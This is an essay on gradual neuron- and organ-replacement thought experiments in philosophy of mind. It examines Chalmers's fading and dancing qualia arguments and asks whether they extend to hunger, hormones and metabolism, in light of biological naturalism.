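# Gradual replacement thought experiments applied to metabolism and feeling

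## The neuron replacement argument and the view it is aimed at

A gradual replacement thought experiment starts with a conscious person and replaces their parts, a few at a time, with artificial ones that do the same work. In the standard version, silicon chips replace the brain's nerve cells. Philosophers use the case to work out what consciousness depends on. If the person would stay conscious to the end, then living tissue matters to consciousness only for what it does, and anything else that did the same would serve as well. David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in 1995.

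The natural opponents of the neuron replacement argument hold that only living things can be conscious. Some add that feelings such as hunger, pain and fear depend not just on the brain but also on other organs, hormones, the nerves that carry signals about the body's condition, and the chemistry that keeps each cell alive. We can imagine replacing those parts too, but whether that would refute the opponents or only assume they are wrong depends a lot on how the original argument works.

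### Consciousness, feeling and the living body

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes his baseline definition of consciousness from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if it feels like something to be that creature. It probably feels like something to be a bat but not to be a stone. Philosophers call the qualities of experience qualia, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

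"Feels like" in Nagel's formula covers any experience. In a narrower sense, a feeling (psychologists also say "affect") is a conscious state such as hunger, pain, fear or a low mood. These states typically feel good or bad, a quality called valence. Seeing a red shirt is also an experience, but it may have little or no valence.

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, blood sugar or breathlessness. Homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps quantities such as blood sugar near the levels it needs to survive. Allostasis is the process by which the body stays stable by changing something, as when blood pressure rises briefly to keep a person from fainting on standing up. Metabolism is the chemical activity by which a living thing takes in energy and matter and uses them to maintain and rebuild itself.

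Seth ties these to feeling through a theory of perception in which the brain continually guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses as new signals arrive. When the signals come from the outside world, the guesses mainly serve to find out what is there. When they come from inside the body, the guesses mainly serve to regulate it, and Seth thinks this fits emotions, which have more to do with good and bad than with objects in space. This part of the theory concerns what feelings are for, and a machine might conceivably regulate itself in the same way. Seth then connects feeling to life by claiming that the regulation extends down to individual cells, neurons included, each of which works to keep itself intact. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell continually makes its own components and boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not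 the factory itself.

### Two senses of biological naturalism

The name "biological naturalism" comes from the philosopher John Searle. He held that processes in the brain cause conscious states, and that these states are higher-level features of the brain which do not reduce to the lower-level ones. He denied more than once that only brains can be conscious. His *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) concluded that thinking requires a brain or a machine with causal powers equivalent to a brain's, which leaves open what the machine is made of. In The New York Review of Books, he rejected the claim that "only systems made of neurons can be conscious". In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allowed that, for all anyone knew, silicon chips or vacuum tubes might work. He consistently rejected the idea that running the right program is enough.

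Two years later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle sounded less open about silicon. He called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that anyone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons entirely in that material, but he labeled this an empirical claim and said that nobody could establish it by reflection alone.

Seth uses the name differently, in a way he describes as now widespread. In his sense, biological naturalism is the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, so a bacterium may feel nothing. (The view that every living system is conscious is called biopsychism.) It follows that a device that is not alive cannot feel anything, however intelligent it is. Seth does not require life to be carbon-based, so an organism with an unfamiliar chemistry could be conscious.

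The two senses of "biological naturalism" differ on whether a device could be conscious if it had all the brain's relevant causal powers but was not alive. Searle would count it as conscious, while Seth's claim rules that out unless being alive is one of those powers. Thought experiments that replace a living body challenge Seth's version, because metabolism and self-maintenance matter only through the requirement of life. Seth's version is also what the term now usually means.

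### Functional organisation and the principle of invariance

The opposing principle needs more precise terms. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system's functional organisation as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among its components, and perhaps between these and the system's inputs and outputs. To specify one, it is enough to give:

1. a number of abstract components;
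2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. a system of dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

The third item can be written as a set of rules sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)), where sᵢ is the state of component i and x is the input, together with a rule y(t+1) = g(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t)) for the output y, though Chalmers does not use this notation. The specification does not include what the components are made of. A physical system has the organisation if it can be divided into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the parts causally affect one another as the rules prescribe. Neurons could satisfy such a specification, and chips could too, in principle.

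Every system has many functional organisations, because one can divide it coarsely or finely. At the coarsest level, a brain is two hemispheres that affect each other. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine what the system can do and is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. He calls two systems functional isomorphs if they share an organisation at such a level and are in corresponding states at the time of comparison. Without the second condition, a person and their sleeping twin would count as isomorphs, though they plainly don't share the same experiences.

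The principle of organisational invariance says that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. Philosophers who resist the principle have two standard counterexamples. In the first, absent qualia, the isomorph experiences nothing. Ned Block's example was the population of China, organised to reproduce the pattern of a brain; Searle mentioned water pipes and wind machines. In the second, inverted qualia, the isomorph has different experiences, so that ripe tomatoes look to it the way the sky looks to the human original. Chalmers grants that a conscious nation seems bizarre, but it seems equally bizarre to him that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, which they do. Intuitions about exotic systems therefore don't settle the question, and he offers the replacement argument as a way to settle it.

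Chalmers argues that absent and inverted qualia are empirically impossible, meaning that they do not occur under the actual laws of nature. He does not argue that they are inconceivable or self-contradictory, and he does not claim to prove even their empirical impossibility. The argument is meant to show that denying invariance is harder to defend than one would have expected. He compares its role to that of Schrödinger's cat in quantum mechanics, which settles nothing by itself but which every interpretation has to deal with. Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether experience is anything over and above organisation. Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism, the view that the right organisation brings experience with it by natural law, whatever experience may be in itself.

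### Invariance is not the same as substrate flexibility

People often conflate two claims by summarising the replacement argument as showing that consciousness "does not depend on the substrate", that is, on the material.

Invariance is the conditional claim that anything sharing a conscious system's functional organisation also shares its experiences. It leaves open whether anything other than a brain ever does share that organisation. Substrate flexibility, a term Seth uses, is the claim that consciousness can occur in some materials other than those of known animals, though perhaps not in all. Either claim could be true without the other. If only living neurons can do everything that neurons do, invariance might hold, but it would not imply that silicon could be conscious, because no silicon isomorph could exist. If consciousness requires life and life can arise in an alien chemistry,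 flexibility holds, but a lifeless isomorph of a human brain, if one were possible, would be a counterexample to invariance.

Invariance implies that silicon could be conscious only if we add the premise that silicon can have the organisation of a conscious brain. Objectors who say that no chip could do everything a neuron does are challenging this premise rather than invariance. Chalmers makes this point in reply to the suggestion that neurons do something no computer could compute. If that is true, he says, a silicon isomorph is impossible, and silicon systems are irrelevant to the principle. Other objectors accept that a chip could do everything a neuron does, but say that experience might still fade. Block's objection that the argument begs the question is of this kind, and it challenges invariance directly.

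Biological naturalism does not have to deny either claim. It conflicts with invariance only if something that is not alive could be a functional isomorph of something conscious. A biological naturalist can accept the principle in full while holding that the relevant organisation includes the work of metabolism and that only living things can carry out that work. This position is easy to miss when the discussion is only about neurons and chips.

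### The thought experiment before Chalmers

Nobody seems to know who invented the case. Searle called it an old chestnut, said he had used it in lectures for years, and assumed that anyone who thought about these topics would think of something like it. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an early version in 1980 in *The 'causal power' of machines*, a short commentary attacking Searle's article of that year. He imagined integrated circuits replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would in all likelihood go on talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it, and what listeners took for words would be only noises to the speaker.

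Pylyshyn thought this consequence astonishing and meant it to count against Searle, though his case concerned meaning, not experience. Searle had compared the mind's ability to refer to things with lactation, which obviously needs the right biochemistry. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a chemical definition and reference is not. He also asked whether the right stuff was assemblies of cells, single neurons, protein molecules or carbon atoms. This question about levels matters more once metabolism comes in. Whichever level Searle named, Pylyshyn said, one could simulate it with the wrong kind of stuff. A defender of Searle can answer that simulating a level is different from having its causal powers, which was Searle's original point, so the exchange moved the disagreement to a lower level without settling it.

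Steven Savitt discussed the theme in another commentary on Searle, published in 1982, though Chalmers's text dates it to 1980. In 1985 Tom Cuda published *Against Neural Chauvinism*, whose title refers to the assumption that only neurons can support a mind. Searle gave his own fullest treatment in 1992. He imagines a patient who is going blind because the brain is deteriorating. Doctors restore normal vision by implanting silicon chips in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. As the deterioration spreads, they implant more, until the patient can hear the chips rattle when shaking their head. Searle used the story to separate consciousness from behaviour. Three years later Chalmers adopted the set-up but required every step to preserve functional organisation at a fine grain, which changes what one can conclude from it.

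### Fading qualia

The first of Chalmers's two arguments is a reductio. It assumes that absent qualia are empirically possible and derives something hard to believe. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience entirely because it consists of silicon and not neurons. Call it Robot.
2. A series of intermediate cases connects the person with Robot. Each differs from the one before by a very small replacement, and each preserves the functional organisation, so that behaviour never changes.
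3. Since the series begins with rich experience and ends with none, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade by degrees.
4. A sudden disappearance would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any known elsewhere. This is very implausible.
5. So somewhere in the middle there is a system, Joe, who is still conscious but whose experiences have faded badly, and who says and judges all the things that the original person would.
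6. Joe is then a rational conscious being with nothing wrong in his cognitive workings who is systematically mistaken about his own experience. This too is very implausible.
7. Therefore the supposition in step 1 is probably false. Robot is conscious, and so is any other isomorph that such a series can reach.

In step 2, the first chip replaces one neuron. Its transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. When a chip replaces the neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can exchange signals over an ordinary digital connection and no longer need transducers between them. As the silicon regions grow, biochemistry remains only at their edges. Chalmers sets aside whether glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, do anything essential. If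 they do, they are components of the organisation and chips will replace them too.

Chalmers argues against sudden disappearance by pointing out that swapping the critical neuron and a chip back and forth would make a whole field of experience disappear and reappear. One could also replace parts of the neuron, until all experience depended on a few molecules. Any particular threshold, such as 50 or 25 per cent, looks arbitrary. To the objection that nature does contain sharp transitions, where a tiny cause has a large effect, Chalmers answers that the dependence in those cases is still continuous. There are intermediate values if one looks closely enough, and intermediate values of experience would mean that experience fades.

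Chalmers's argument rests mainly on the case of Joe, whom he places at a basketball game among shouting fans. The original person sees vivid red and yellow uniforms, hears the din, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. Joe perhaps sees tepid pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels a very mild twinge. Yet he exclaims about the bright colours, complains of the noise and reports the headache exactly as the original person would. If judgement is a matter of how a system functions, he also judges that he has these intense experiences. The headache is the only clear case of feeling in the example, but Chalmers does not treat it separately from the colours, so he assumes that whatever is true of seeing red is also true of feeling pain.

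Experience does fade as people drift off to sleep, and there is presumably less and less of it going back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites. Chalmers replies that function fades along with experience in these cases, whereas in Joe's case only the experience fades. A drowsy person does not believe that they are wide awake, and a dog with poorer colour experience also tells fewer colours apart.

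Some real patients are also badly wrong about their experience. People with blindness denial insist that they can see when they almost certainly cannot. Chalmers replies that their mechanisms for forming beliefs are damaged, and that anything can happen when those mechanisms are damaged. His premise covers only unimpaired systems, and Joe is by construction as unimpaired as the original person. But restricting the premise in this way also reduces the evidence for it. Every rational, healthy judge of experience encountered so far has been a living animal with all its neurons, so the premise extends a regularity about such animals to a creature that is half silicon. Doubts about how well people know even their own ordinary feelings make the premise harder still to defend.

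Replacing neurons may be technically impossible, but prosthetic limbs exist, Chalmers expected prosthetic eyes, and he sees no bar in principle to a prosthetic neuron. If silicon neurons turned out to be too bulky to fit in a skull, that would have no bearing on consciousness. The argument also extends beyond silicon. A network of tiny people could replace the neurons one by one. Each person could then take on the work of several neurons, leaving written records for the others, until a single clerk with a mass of paper did everything. Chalmers says that, by the same reasoning, the whole system would have experiences, though they would not be the clerk's. Some readers will take this conclusion as a reason to re-examine step 6.

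### Dancing qualia

The fading argument, if it works, shows that isomorphs are conscious, but not that they have the same experiences as the original person. If the person sees red where the silicon isomorph sees blue, the intermediate systems might see shades of purple. None of them need be seriously mistaken, because they do experience every distinction they claim to experience. Chalmers therefore needs a second argument, which he regards as the stronger of the two.

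He again imagines a series of systems leading from the person to the isomorph, this time with 10 per cent of the brain replaced by silicon, then 20, and so on up to 90. Ten jumps lead from the person, who sees red, to the isomorph, who sees blue. Red and blue are too far apart for all ten jumps to be too small to notice, so two neighbouring systems must differ in at most a tenth of their make-up and yet have noticeably different experiences. We can take one to be an ordinary person who sees red. The other, Bill, has a silicon circuit in place of one region of neurons and, for simplicity, sees blue.

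Chalmers then imagines that a surgeon builds a copy of Bill's circuit and installs it in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch. The backup has no effect while the neural circuit is in control. Flipping the switch disconnects the neural circuit's outputs and puts the silicon circuit in control. The inputs to both circuits can stay attached the whole time, so that each is always in the appropriate state. After the switch, the person is the same as Bill in every respect that matters, apart from the idle neural tissue. If Bill sees blue when he looks at the apple on the desk, so does the person. Flipping the switch back makes the apple look red again, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance" between red and blue.

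The person notices nothing, because the functional organisation after each flip is the same as it would have been without it. There is no surprise, exclamation or lapse of attention and, on any functional view of judgement, no new thought that something has changed. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational and attentive person's experience could switch between red and blue without the person being able to tell. If it could, he adds, people could not be sure it isn't already happening to them, since the molecules that carry out the brain's functions change all the time while the functions stay the same.

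The same device can be used against absent qualia, with the switch taking experience from vivid to faint and back. If the feeling were a throbbing headache, it would fade to a twinge at every other flip, while the sufferer kept asking for aspirin in the same tone of voice.

The figure of one-tenth is meant to keep the replaced portion from being too large or too small. If it were half the brain, one could suggest that each flip creates a new person, who would have no change to notice. Chalmers thinks that 20 or 25 per cent might still be safe. If the portion is small, very mild differences can go unnoticed. Nine shades may lie between a dark red and a slightly darker one, each indistinguishable from the next, and a difference that small could in principle depend on the material. He doubts that this matters much, partly because experience of colour probably depends on a small area of the brain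 that a single replacement could cover. He also admits that the argument leaves gaps for isomorphs that run much faster or slower than a brain, for those with a different history, and for experiences at the edge of attention. In each case he argues that a view that relied on the gap would be arbitrary.

He suggests that someone might perform the experiment, then says there would be no point, because we already know that the subject will report a constant red and become more convinced of invariance. He thinks such evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. It seems weaker than that, because the design guarantees the report whether or not the experience changes, so the report could not help anyone decide between the two hypotheses. The case adds vividness to the fading argument and a sharper statement of what the opponent has to accept.

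Arnold Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* presents a related argument in which a large piece of the brain is replaced in a single step. A mad surgeon replaces the left half of your visual cortex overnight with a device made of wires and transistors that has the same effects on the rest of the brain. The next day you treat both sides of your visual field as looking alike. Zuboff claims to know *a priori* that it is absurd to suppose the right side could look completely different or be blank, so he concludes that sameness of function logically determines sameness of experience. This conclusion is much stronger than Chalmers's, and it depends on the idea that any change in experience must be able to show in what you say or do.

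Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, adds pain to the thought experiment to challenge integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a measure of how far the parts of a system influence one another as a whole. The theory's leading proponent, Giulio Tononi, holds that a digital simulation of a brain would experience nothing. Shanahan imagines that Tononi's brain is converted into a simulation without his knowledge. The simulated Tononi is tortured, screams and begs, and then has his neurons restored. According to the theory, nobody suffered, yet the restored Tononi remembers the torture and complains about it. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory wiped afterwards, and bets that not even a committed and impoverished adherent of the theory would accept. He is probably right, but a refusal might only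 show that people are reluctant to risk agony by relying on a theory, which would be sensible even if the chance of the theory being wrong were quite modest.

### Going blind while the voice carries on

Searle had already described three possible effects of the implants on his patient, and he thought none could be ruled out in advance of the evidence. In one, the patient's mental life continues unchanged. In another, it continues but the patient gradually loses control of the body, ending up paralysed and fully conscious while the doctors declare brain death and propose to unplug the system within the patient's hearing. Searle noted that Guillain-Barré syndrome can similarly leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious.

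In the remaining outcome, which troubles the fading argument, the chips keep behaviour normal while consciousness shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice, beyond their control, report a red object. Observers see nothing wrong, although the patient experiences a gradual death. Searle concluded that the brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to cause behaviour, so either could exist without the other.

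If this is how fading would go, step 6 of Chalmers's argument fails, because the patient is not mistaken about anything. They know exactly what is happening but have no way to say so.

Chalmers replies that the system has no room for the new beliefs. Except on a very strong form of dualism, believing "I can't see anything" must make some difference to how a system works, even if it doesn't change what the system says. But the half-replaced brain works just as the original did, at a fine grain. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done before the operation, when they helped support thoughts about a basketball game, and the chips are unlikely to produce the horror. So nothing in the system could be the patient's amazement or wish to cry out. Chalmers finds it less plausible that a change of material could turn enjoyment of a game into the conviction of being trapped in a bad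 horror film than that it could turn some reds into blues.

This seems right about the case that Chalmers describes, but Searle may have been describing a different one. He stipulated that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole, which is a much looser condition than matching every neuron. Chips that met it might take over the patient's speech and cut the surviving neurons off from it. Those neurons could then be in an entirely new state, which might well amount to terror. Searle's inner blindness is therefore coherent if the replacement is coarse, but anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on the workings of the brain cannot accept it if the replacement is fine-grained. Similarly, the principle does not apply to the case of paralysis, because if the patient loses control of the body, the chips have not preserved the organisation.

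Opponents of invariance must then hold either that Joe's experiences have faded without his noticing or that experience disappears suddenly during the replacement. Chalmers agrees that they can accept either without contradiction.

### Whether it is an argument about heaps

A sorites argument, named after the Greek word for heap, starts from the premises that a million grains of sand make a heap and that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap, which is false, so something is wrong with the reasoning. The neuron replacement argument looks similar, and some versions of it are sorites arguments. Seth begins his sketch of the thought experiment by asking why, if replacing one brain cell makes no difference to consciousness, replacing a hundred or all of them should, and this phrasing invites the same objection.

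Chalmers's version does not assume that one more chip can make no difference. A sorites argument gets its force from ignoring the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers allows a continuum between full experience and none, then gives a separate reason for thinking that no one could be in the middle of it, which is that such a being would be badly wrong about itself. This reply succeeds as far as it goes, but the small steps serve only to produce Joe, and the rest of the argument depends on whether a being like him is believable.

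Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that one can resist Chalmers's conclusion on two assumptions, one of which is that consciousness is vague at its boundaries. If it is, there may be no definite answer to whether some systems are conscious, and it seems less clear that consciousness must either fade or suddenly disappear.

### The body that stays in place

Chalmers says little about the body. He asks the reader to imagine that throughout the series the internal system "is connected to a body", receiving bodily inputs through transducers and producing movements through effectors. The body itself stays the same throughout. In the final case, chips have replaced every neuron and no biochemical mechanism plays an essential role in the system, but the system here is only the brain. When he replaces the neurons with a crowd of people outside the skull, he gives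 them radio links so that they can keep controlling the same body.

He does not say what that body is made of, but the natural reading is that the person at the basketball game has a body of flesh, with a working nose, stomach, heart and liver. He does not mention hormones, blood sugar or the cells' supply of energy. If these affect the chips at all, they do so as inputs, through a transducer that has to respond to them as the lost neuron would have done. The chips have no metabolism of their own, which is already a large loss if each neuron's self-maintenance matters. But if feeling depends on the regulation of a living body, almost everything important is still there. The final system might well count as a living thing with an artificial brain, and a biological naturalist of that sort could agree that it still has headaches while still holding that only living systems are conscious.

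Chalmers's definition of functional organisation isn't limited to the brain, although his example is. He defines it in terms of components, their states and the dependency relations between them, and he includes whatever components are needed to determine what the system is disposed to do. He includes glial cells if they play a non-trivial role, and a pancreas could be included on the same condition.

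## Extending the replacement to organs, hormones and metabolism

Hunger suits this extension better than the experience of watching basketball, because it feels bad, depends on organs far from the skull, and concerns the body's supply of energy. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett quotes Descartes, who wrote that hunger, thirst and pain teach us that we are not in our bodies merely as a sailor is in a ship, but so mixed up with them as to make a single thing.

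Henrietta is a patient in William Lycan's book *Consciousness* (1987), and he retells her story in *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009). A virus is destroying her central nervous system, and surgeons replace it a few neurons at a time with tiny electronic devices. Her intelligence, her poetry and her descriptions of her inner life don't change. Lycan adds in a parenthesis that the surgeons may also replace "much of the rest of Henrietta", but he doesn't say which parts, or what those parts did. He argues that the burden is on anyone who thinks Henrietta has stopped feeling to say what stopped it, even if the moment is vague. He doesn't offer the story as a proof.

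The philosopher Douglas Long took up the parenthesis in a comment on Lycan's essay. Long thinks behaviour expresses feeling only if it arises from a creature's natural needs, such as the need for food. If the surgeons replaced only Henrietta's nervous system, and the replacement controlled her living organs and limbs, she could perhaps still count as a living organism with human needs. If they also replaced the organs, until only an inorganic replica was left, Long would no longer take its behaviour to express feelings. His view reverses the usual emphasis, because it implies that the organs may matter more than the neurons.

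Nobody seems to have published a version that follows one feeling through all of these operations. The sequence below, metabolic replacement, is a composite that starts outside the skull and works inward.

### One missed lunch

Several hours after Henrietta's last meal, her pancreas is secreting less insulin and her liver is releasing stored glucose to keep her blood sugar steady. Her empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that promotes eating. The vagus nerve carries signals from her gut to the base of her brain. Neurons in the hypothalamus, a small brain region that helps regulate appetite, respond to the hormones and the nerve's signals. She feels hollow and irritable and says she would like a sandwich.

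The surgeons begin with Henrietta's pancreas and liver, which control her blood sugar. The artificial organs have to handle real glucose, because the rest of her body still runs on it. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, describe how the brain adjusts its own supply. It prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, while the pancreas releases less insulin and muscle and fat take up less glucose, which leaves more in the blood. The cortisol then acts on receptors in the brain and regulates the system that released it. The new organs must therefore respond to the brain as well as feed it, which a timed dispenser could not do. If they do, they play the same causal role as the old ones, and blood sugar rises and falls with meals, exertion and alarm as it did before. However, Henrietta has lost living liver cells that used some of the fuel they handled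 to run and rebuild themselves, and the device that replaced them does not rebuild itself.

The surgeons next replace the adrenal glands, the hormone-secreting cells of the stomach and the other glands that affect appetite. The replacements release the same hormones in the same amounts at the same times, from reservoirs that a technician refills, so each hormone keeps its effects. Henrietta no longer has living cells that make these hormones and maintain themselves. Dennett would not expect this to matter in itself. He says that adrenaline no more contains fear than whiskey contains silliness, and presumably ghrelin does not contain hunger either. He compares the molecules that pass between nerve cells to keys that fit locks, and says that in principle one could change all the locks and use different keys. He thinks this is impossible in practice, because too much of the body's information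 processing is already embedded in these particular molecules. The surgeons would therefore be wise to keep the original hormones for as long as anything in Henrietta responds to them.

The surgeons then replace the vagus nerve with a cable that keeps the pattern and timing of the signals from the gut. Dennett describes a real precedent, an artificial link that can restore hearing after cancer has destroyed the auditory nerve. He says the link's material makes no difference as long as the information gets through without loss or distortion. But he also warns against treating the whole nervous system as a set of insulated wires. At virtually every junction, nerve cells release and respond to molecules that alter how other cells behave, so the signalling system has points of contact with the rest of the body almost everywhere. One can ignore this when replacing a single nerve, but he says that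 ignoring it in general is possible only in "a fantastic thought experiment", such as this one. His warning concerns the difficulty of the work. He accepts only two reasons for thinking that materials matter to a mind, speed and the number of these contacts, and both concern what the materials can do.

The brain cells that receive the signals are replaced next. Chalmers's chip replaces a whole neuron at once, including everything the neuron did to stay alive. For hunger, it helps to split this into two operations. In the first, a device takes over receiving and sending signals, while the rest of the cell goes on burning glucose, rebuilding itself and supplying the device with current. The device responds to ghrelin, the vagus nerve and blood sugar as the cell did, and the cell no longer builds its own channels, receptors and junctions with other cells. Even this is difficult, because some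 neurons in the hypothalamus measure glucose by burning it. Burning glucose raises their level of ATP, the molecule in which cells carry energy for immediate use. The ATP closes channels in the cell's membrane, and the cell fires more. The device therefore has to sense how much energy the cell has.

The last operation removes what is left of the cell. A battery supplies the power and technicians replace broken components. The device still sends every signal that the neuron would have sent, using a calculated value in place of the ATP level, but the cell's energy supply and self-repair have ended. If the surgeons do the same throughout the body, nothing in Henrietta uses glucose as fuel any more, although her artificial organs still regulate it and signal when it runs low. At one o'clock she asks for a sandwich. Long suggests that a robot at this stage might go on voicing outdated information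 about the human Henrietta, and her request looks like a good example, since she no longer needs the sugar.

Most of these operations appear separately in published work. Dennett discusses artificial hearts and nerves, Chalmers replaces the brain cells, and Lycan and Long allow for the other organs without going into detail. The composite adds the choice of hunger, the order of the operations, and the split between a neuron's signalling and its upkeep.

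### A living brain in an artificial body

If the surgeons replace the whole body but stop before they reach the brain, Henrietta is close to being a brain in a vat. Philosophers usually imagine the vat as a tank of nutrients with a supercomputer attached, which sends the brain the impulses a body would send. According to Cosmelli and Thompson, such a vat would have to carry away waste and supply oxygen and glucose region by region, since blood flow in a healthy brain follows local activity. (Roy and Sherrington proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1890.) The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Its needs at any instant depend on what it is doing then, so nobody could program the supply in advance.

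Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any vat that worked would be a surrogate body. The brain and the vat would regulate each other. The combined system would have to control the flow of matter and energy through itself, as well as its own sensing and movement in the world. They call this their null hypothesis, the assumption to start from until someone shows otherwise.

Cosmelli and Thompson challenge the idea that we could take the body away while holding everything in the brain constant. They think that if some brain processes cannot happen without a body, and consciousness needs those processes, we have reason to count the body as part of what consciousness consists in, and not merely as its life support. The inference seems too quick, because a brain also stops working without oxygen, and few people would say that oxygen is part of an experience. Cosmelli and Thompson would reply that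 nobody has a clear test for separating what supports consciousness from what makes it up. That is true, but it counts against confident answers on either side. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna attributes to Andy Clark the cautious view that the machinery of conscious experience is all neural, and rejects it. On Clark's view, Henrietta's hunger should survive every operation outside her nervous system, as long as her brain receives the right signals.

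For metabolic replacement, the more important question is whether the surrogate body has to be alive. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, say that the minimal biological requirements for consciousness include a living body. But most of the physiology in their earlier paper concerns how responsive the body must be. That paper even allows for synthetic blood vessels, as long as they adjust to the brain's demands as real ones do. From this need for responsiveness, Cosmelli and Thompson infer that the supporting system will "most likely" also have to maintain itself. Henrietta's artificial organs respond to her brain from moment to moment but don't maintain themselves, because technicians do that. The physiology does rule out the simple vat, and with it any version of the thought experiment in which a computer plays back recorded hunger signals to a passive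 brain.

### Signals, power and self-production

Whether the surgeons have removed Henrietta's metabolism depends on what "metabolism" means. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses to decide whether "creatures" that exist only in computers could be alive. In the weakest sense, metabolising means only depending on energy, which anything running on a computer does. In a stronger sense, an individual must have its own limited store of energy and use it to act. Grey Walter's mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, met this standard. They were small mid-twentieth-century robots that moved about the floor and stopped from time to time to recharge their batteries.

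In the strongest sense of metabolism, the biologist's, an organism uses energy and matter to build and repair its own body, which the robots Elmer and Elsie did not do. It also stores energy for shortages, converts it into a form its cells can use, and disposes of the waste. In the version published the following year, Boden calls this the body's self-production. She thinks only this kind of metabolism is essential to life. Artificial limbs and pacemakers lack it, so she doesn't count them as strictly alive, even when the wearer comes to feel that a limb is part of the body.

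Boden was asking about life, not feeling, so she didn't need to include the signals that metabolism produces in hunger. The brain uses levels of glucose and ATP to monitor the state of the body. How well the replacement argument works therefore depends on which of three roles of metabolism it addresses: producing signals, supplying power (which covers Boden's two weaker senses), or self-production.

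The replacement argument extends easily to signals. A functional organisation is a pattern of dependencies among states, and one of these is the dependence of a neuron's firing on the level of ATP. A chip that replaces the neuron has to copy this dependence, and once it does, we can run the fading argument on hunger just as Chalmers ran it on colours. Henrietta says and judges that she is ravenous, so if her hunger has faded to a faint pang, she is badly wrong about it even though nothing is wrong with her reasoning. The same holds for hormones and nerve signals. Clark describes one strand of research on embodiment as "extended functionalism", which treats the body as one element among several, alongside the brain and the world, and so gives functionalists more parts to realise in other materials. Another strand holds that the fine details of a creature's body are a major constraint on what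 its mind can be. Someone who holds this second view could still accept everything said here about signals, because the surgeons have to copy any detail that affects a signal.

Power is harder to replace. A wall socket would keep Henrietta's devices running, but it wouldn't reproduce hunger, which has to do with running low. The surgeons would have to give her a limited store of energy, fill it from what she eats, and let its level affect her as her blood sugar once did. They would also have to copy the way a brain short of fuel works less well before it stops. People become slow and irritable, and they feel dizzy if they stand up too fast because the blood supply to the brain briefly drops. A functional isomorph has to become slow, irritable and dizzy in the same circumstances.

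The power supply also affects signalling in ways unrelated to energy shortage. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith gives the example of nitric oxide, a small molecule that diffuses through the brain and influences how connections between neurons change. Neurons, blood vessels and glial cells all release it and take it up. He concludes that the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism is porous. A defender of invariance can reply that the replacement should copy each of these effects too, which seems possible in principle. The only feature of the power supply left uncopied would then be the need for energy, which chips share. So the argument works, but it requires a device far more elaborate than the chip Chalmers asks us to imagine.

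### The dilemma over self-production

Suppose Henrietta's new parts also maintain and rebuild themselves by extracting materials from her food, making their own replacement components and keeping up the boundaries between themselves and their surroundings. The surgeons have then re-created her metabolism in another material rather than removed it. Boden accepts that an artefact with an exotic biochemistry, perhaps not even based on carbon, might deserve to be called alive, and Seth allows for living things with an unfamiliar chemistry. Henrietta would have become an odd organism, and if she still felt hungry, that would not be a counterexample to the claim that only living things feel.

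If Henrietta's new parts do not rebuild themselves, more than her material has changed. Each component of a living neuron is made by other components and lasts only while they repair or replace it. The parts of a chip do not depend on each other in this way. A defender of biological naturalism can say that this is a difference in organisation, so Henrietta is no longer a functional isomorph of her former self and the principle of invariance does not apply to her. Chalmers can hardly object to the form of this reply, since he gives a similar answer to critics who say that neurons do something no computer could compute.

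Godfrey-Smith defends a view of this kind. He thinks that the usual candidates are not copies, because they do different things, and he doesn't claim that biological materials have a special power that a perfect copy would lack. Living activity is part of the functional profile, and familiar computers share only the coarser parts of that profile, such as perceiving and learning in a broad sense. He gives the example of a neuron exposed repeatedly to the same stimulus, which fires differently each time because use keeps changing it, while engineers build computers so that mere use changes them as little as possible. As chips replace Henrietta's neurons, he would expect her behaviour to drift, at least in fine detail. Chalmers's stipulation that behaviour and judgement stay the same would then be false. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether someone could build living activity artificially, but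 says that doing so would require a different path from familiar projects in AI and robotics.

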